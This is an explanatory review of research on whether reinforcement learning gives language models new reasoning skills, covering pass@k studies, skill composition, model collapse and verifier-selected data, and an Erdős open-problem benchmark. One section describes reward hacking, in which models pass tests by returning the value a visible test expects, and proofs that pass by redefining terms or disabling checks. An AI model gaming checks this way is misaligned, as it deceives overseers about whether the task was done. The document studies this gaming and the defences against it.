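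Even if they are right, the training is valuable. Someone who asks a question once can't use an answer that appears in one of 256 attempts, unless they can also recognise it. Karan and Du's sampling algorithm nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics without any training, which supports the view that the base model was already capable of much of the improvement.

A model's score can rise just because it learns to finish in time, since an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) isolated this effect in 20 released models by comparing each with the model it started from. The starting models had already learned to write long chains of reasoning. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing in time made up 82% of the change in scores. On one group of problems, the starting models scored 44% with a tight limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens,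 more than the trained models' 68%.

When the starting models had enough tokens, training mostly made their finished answers right more often. Problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight tries accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the gain. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and about five of these successes (3.5%) held up on resampling or reading.

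The main opposing claim is that training for much longer than usual expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who report this result for their ProRL method. In Yang's test of the later ProRL v2, the entire gain on physics at its 8,000-token training limit came from finishing more answers. This is weak evidence against the original claim, because Yang counted a problem as newly solved only if the starting model had finished all eight attempts, and at that limit it often hadn't.

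A model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a growing number of others were no longer solved, so the gains didn't show in the total. When the researchers trained only on a group of very hard problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, also counted gains and losses separately and found that more questions lost a correct solution than gained one.

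The total doesn't always fall. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Accuracy with one try rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that training only brought out existing knowledge, because the model could already solve nearly all the problems. Classifiers that detected reasoning mistakes from the model's activations also worked about equally well at every stage.

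Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that practice on solvable problems can make longer ones solvable, because the chance of completing a solution shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step solution about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 7.7% of tries. Given 256 tries, the model would almost certainly fail at the lower accuracy and succeed at the higher one, even though it could already do every step.

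### Learning to combine skills

Experiments with invented tasks give clearer evidence, because researchers control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings of letters. One function might reverse a string and another might double its first letter. After a model had learned such functions individually, reinforcement learning taught it to apply one to the output of another, including in combinations it had not seen. The skill extended to longer chains than those in training and carried over to a different task whose basic skills the model already knew. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

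*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result for chains of arithmetic problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved the model if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two, but not if it had covered only the individual skills. This may be because a model that never links the problems together produces no successes to reward.

The choice of practice tasks also matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models that practised single insertions and deletions barely improved on tasks that mixed the two, while models that practised the mixed tasks improved on both single and mixed tasks. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 10.46% on the hardest kind of combination after supervised fine-tuning on combined examples, but 36.93% when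 it first learned the separate skills and then used reinforcement learning to practise combining them.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which a player must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 22 from 3, 5 and 7 as 3 × 5 + 7. They grouped solutions by how their operations nest. RL training helped models use more numbers than they had practised with and find solutions with unfamiliar structures, an improvement that pass@k alone wouldn't show.

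This kind of generalisation seems to have limits. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing objects. The models could combine features they had learned separately, but they solved almost no problems involving qualitatively different motion, such as perfectly periodic paths. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts, improved only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice tasks were difficult but within reach.

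These results suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways that no training example showed, but the model must already have the individual skills and succeed at least occasionally during training.

Researchers can separate the two views for ordinary models only with problems that the base model almost never solves. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) collects 181 competition-style problems that at least one of its base models failed to solve in 1,024 tries, including 41 that all of them failed. The models it tested after reinforcement learning, including one from the ProRL work, did not solve substantially more. Even 1,024 failures can't rule out a rare ability, since a model that succeeds 0.3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

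A trained model would show convincing evidence of new ability if it regularly solved such problems by valid reasoning, in fresh samples with the same token limit. Finding those solutions in the base model after more sampling would favour the other view. Researchers could run a stronger test by pretraining a model on text that they know lacks a certain combination of skills, as the experiments with invented tasks do on a small scale.

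### Training on unchecked output

A model's output can also become ordinary training text for another model. If that output isn't checked, each generation can be worse than the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*.

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare material is lost first. A statement with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. If it is missing, a model that learns those samples perfectly will never produce it, and the next model can't recover it. Each model also introduces errors, which accumulate.

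Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small model from Meta on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage. They trained the next model on the continuations and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task but predicted real articles less well. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote more about architecture, but by the fifth generation the model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. The decline was only minor when each generation's training data kept a random 10% of the real text.

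On the real web, generated text joins older text instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases by training a series of networks with 9 million parameters on simple children's stories. The table gives each network's loss on the original kind of story:

| Training text for each new network | First | Fourth | Tenth |
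|---|---|---|---|
| Only the previous network's stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same, but more stories each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| Only the previous network's stories, written at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The original stories and all those written since | 1.82 | 1.74 | not tested |

Low temperature did by far the most damage when new stories replaced the old ones. It can improve a single answer by removing unlikely mistakes, but it also removes the unusual material that the next network needs.

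Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the benefit of accumulation with a simple linear model. If new data replace the old, the error after n generations is n times the original error. If the data accumulate, it is only

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times the original error. After ten generations, the factors are 10 and 1.55, and the second never exceeds 1.65.

Accumulating data prevented collapse in these experiments, but that doesn't show that a model's unchecked output is useful. The networks trained on accumulated stories also trained for more steps, which may explain why their loss fell slightly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues (2024) in which too much generated data left the final model worse than one trained only on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also cites evidence that the share of real data has to stay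 high enough.

### Selecting generated data with a verifier

A verifier can make generated data better than the model's average output. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a network to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. With greedy decoding, 20.2% of its answers were within 1% of the correct values. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, the best one was that accurate 60.4% of the time. But the network often could not identify the good answers it produced, and the candidate it gave the highest probability was that accurate only 19.2% of the time.

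The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. Let φ be the probability that it keeps a right answer and ψ the probability that it keeps a wrong one. Feng and colleagues prove that, in an idealised task with two possible answers and unlimited data, training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The limit p* is the error rate at which the verifier keeps as many wrong answers as right ones. For the verifier that accepts every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones, p* is 95.2%. A model that is wrong 98% of the time is above this limit, so training on its accepted answers would teach the next model the wrong ones. If its success rate rose from 2% to 5%, the accepted answers would include slightly more right ones than wrong ones. With more than two possible answers, training could tolerate more errors if they were spread across different wrong answers, for the same reason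 that a vote can.

Feng and colleagues also trained models on verified eigenvalues and on selected news summaries. Even with imperfect selection, the new models could outperform the ones that had generated the data, while training on unselected output made them worse. Using Llama 3, a stronger model, to select Llama 2's summaries gave worse results than using Llama 2 itself.

### When the check is weaker than the goal

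A model trained against a verifier learns whatever passes, including insecure code if the tests don't check security. It can also learn to pass tests without doing the task. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment, some solutions returned the value a visible test expected. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts solve a problem and another 1% use this trick. Both score 1, so training raises their probabilities by the same factor. When nearly every attempt passes, a third of them use the trick. The share could be higher if the trick works on many problems while each real solution works on only one.

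Checking only the final answer has a similar weakness in mathematics. Yue and colleagues examined six difficult problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition, that their trained model had answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. They found valid reasoning for only four. The correct answers to the other two may have been lucky guesses, but training would still have rewarded them.

Checks can be stricter when a solution can be written as a formal proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Lean, a programming language for proofs that software can check. A submission could still pass without proving the intended claim, either by redefining a term so that the claim becomes trivial or by switching off part of the checking. The proof checker therefore compares the claim and its definitions with a trusted copy, then runs the entire proof through Lean's core again.

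SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that someone still has to make sure the formal claim expresses the intended problem. Formal proofs can also be far longer than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof, generated by an OpenAI model, that took 1.2 million lines to express in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

### Solving open problems

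Open problems can test whether a model can go beyond the solutions in its training data. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. They selected problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

Each of five models got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, settled none. In further attempts with different setups and larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and 172 of them, on 56 other conjectures, produced no solution. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many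 of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI.

One of the two results from the fixed-budget run, about colouring graphs, contradicts what the experts expected. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and colouring it means giving connected points different colours. Suppose that any n points of an infinite graph need only two colours after a few lines are removed, and that the number of lines to remove grows very slowly with n. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slow the growth. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are always sufficient if the growth is slow enough.

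The model can't have copied this proof from its training text, because no proof existed when that text was collected. According to Epoch AI, none of the models it had evaluated by late October had a knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, when all 68 problems were still unsolved. The models also had no internet access during the attempts. A model that only repeated the experts' opinion would have given the wrong answer.

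But the result doesn't show how much the model's success depended on its pretraining corpus. Adamczewski and Bloom caution that a solution to an open problem may recombine known techniques, and that experts need time to judge how new its ideas are. GPT-6 Astra also had the Lean proof assistant, a computer algebra system, and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It could spend many hours trying ideas and checking them, so search and feedback during the attempt may have contributed as much to its success as anything it learned in training.

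The experiment also included no version of GPT-6 Astra without reinforcement learning or with a different corpus. Comparing the base model with the finished one, using the same tools and budget, would help show what the later training added. To measure the effect of poor text, developers would have to repeat pretraining with a cleaner or dirtier corpus and change nothing else. The mathematical literature is among the more carefully checked text a model can learn from, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how a model would perform in fields where reliable text is scarce and no verifier exists.
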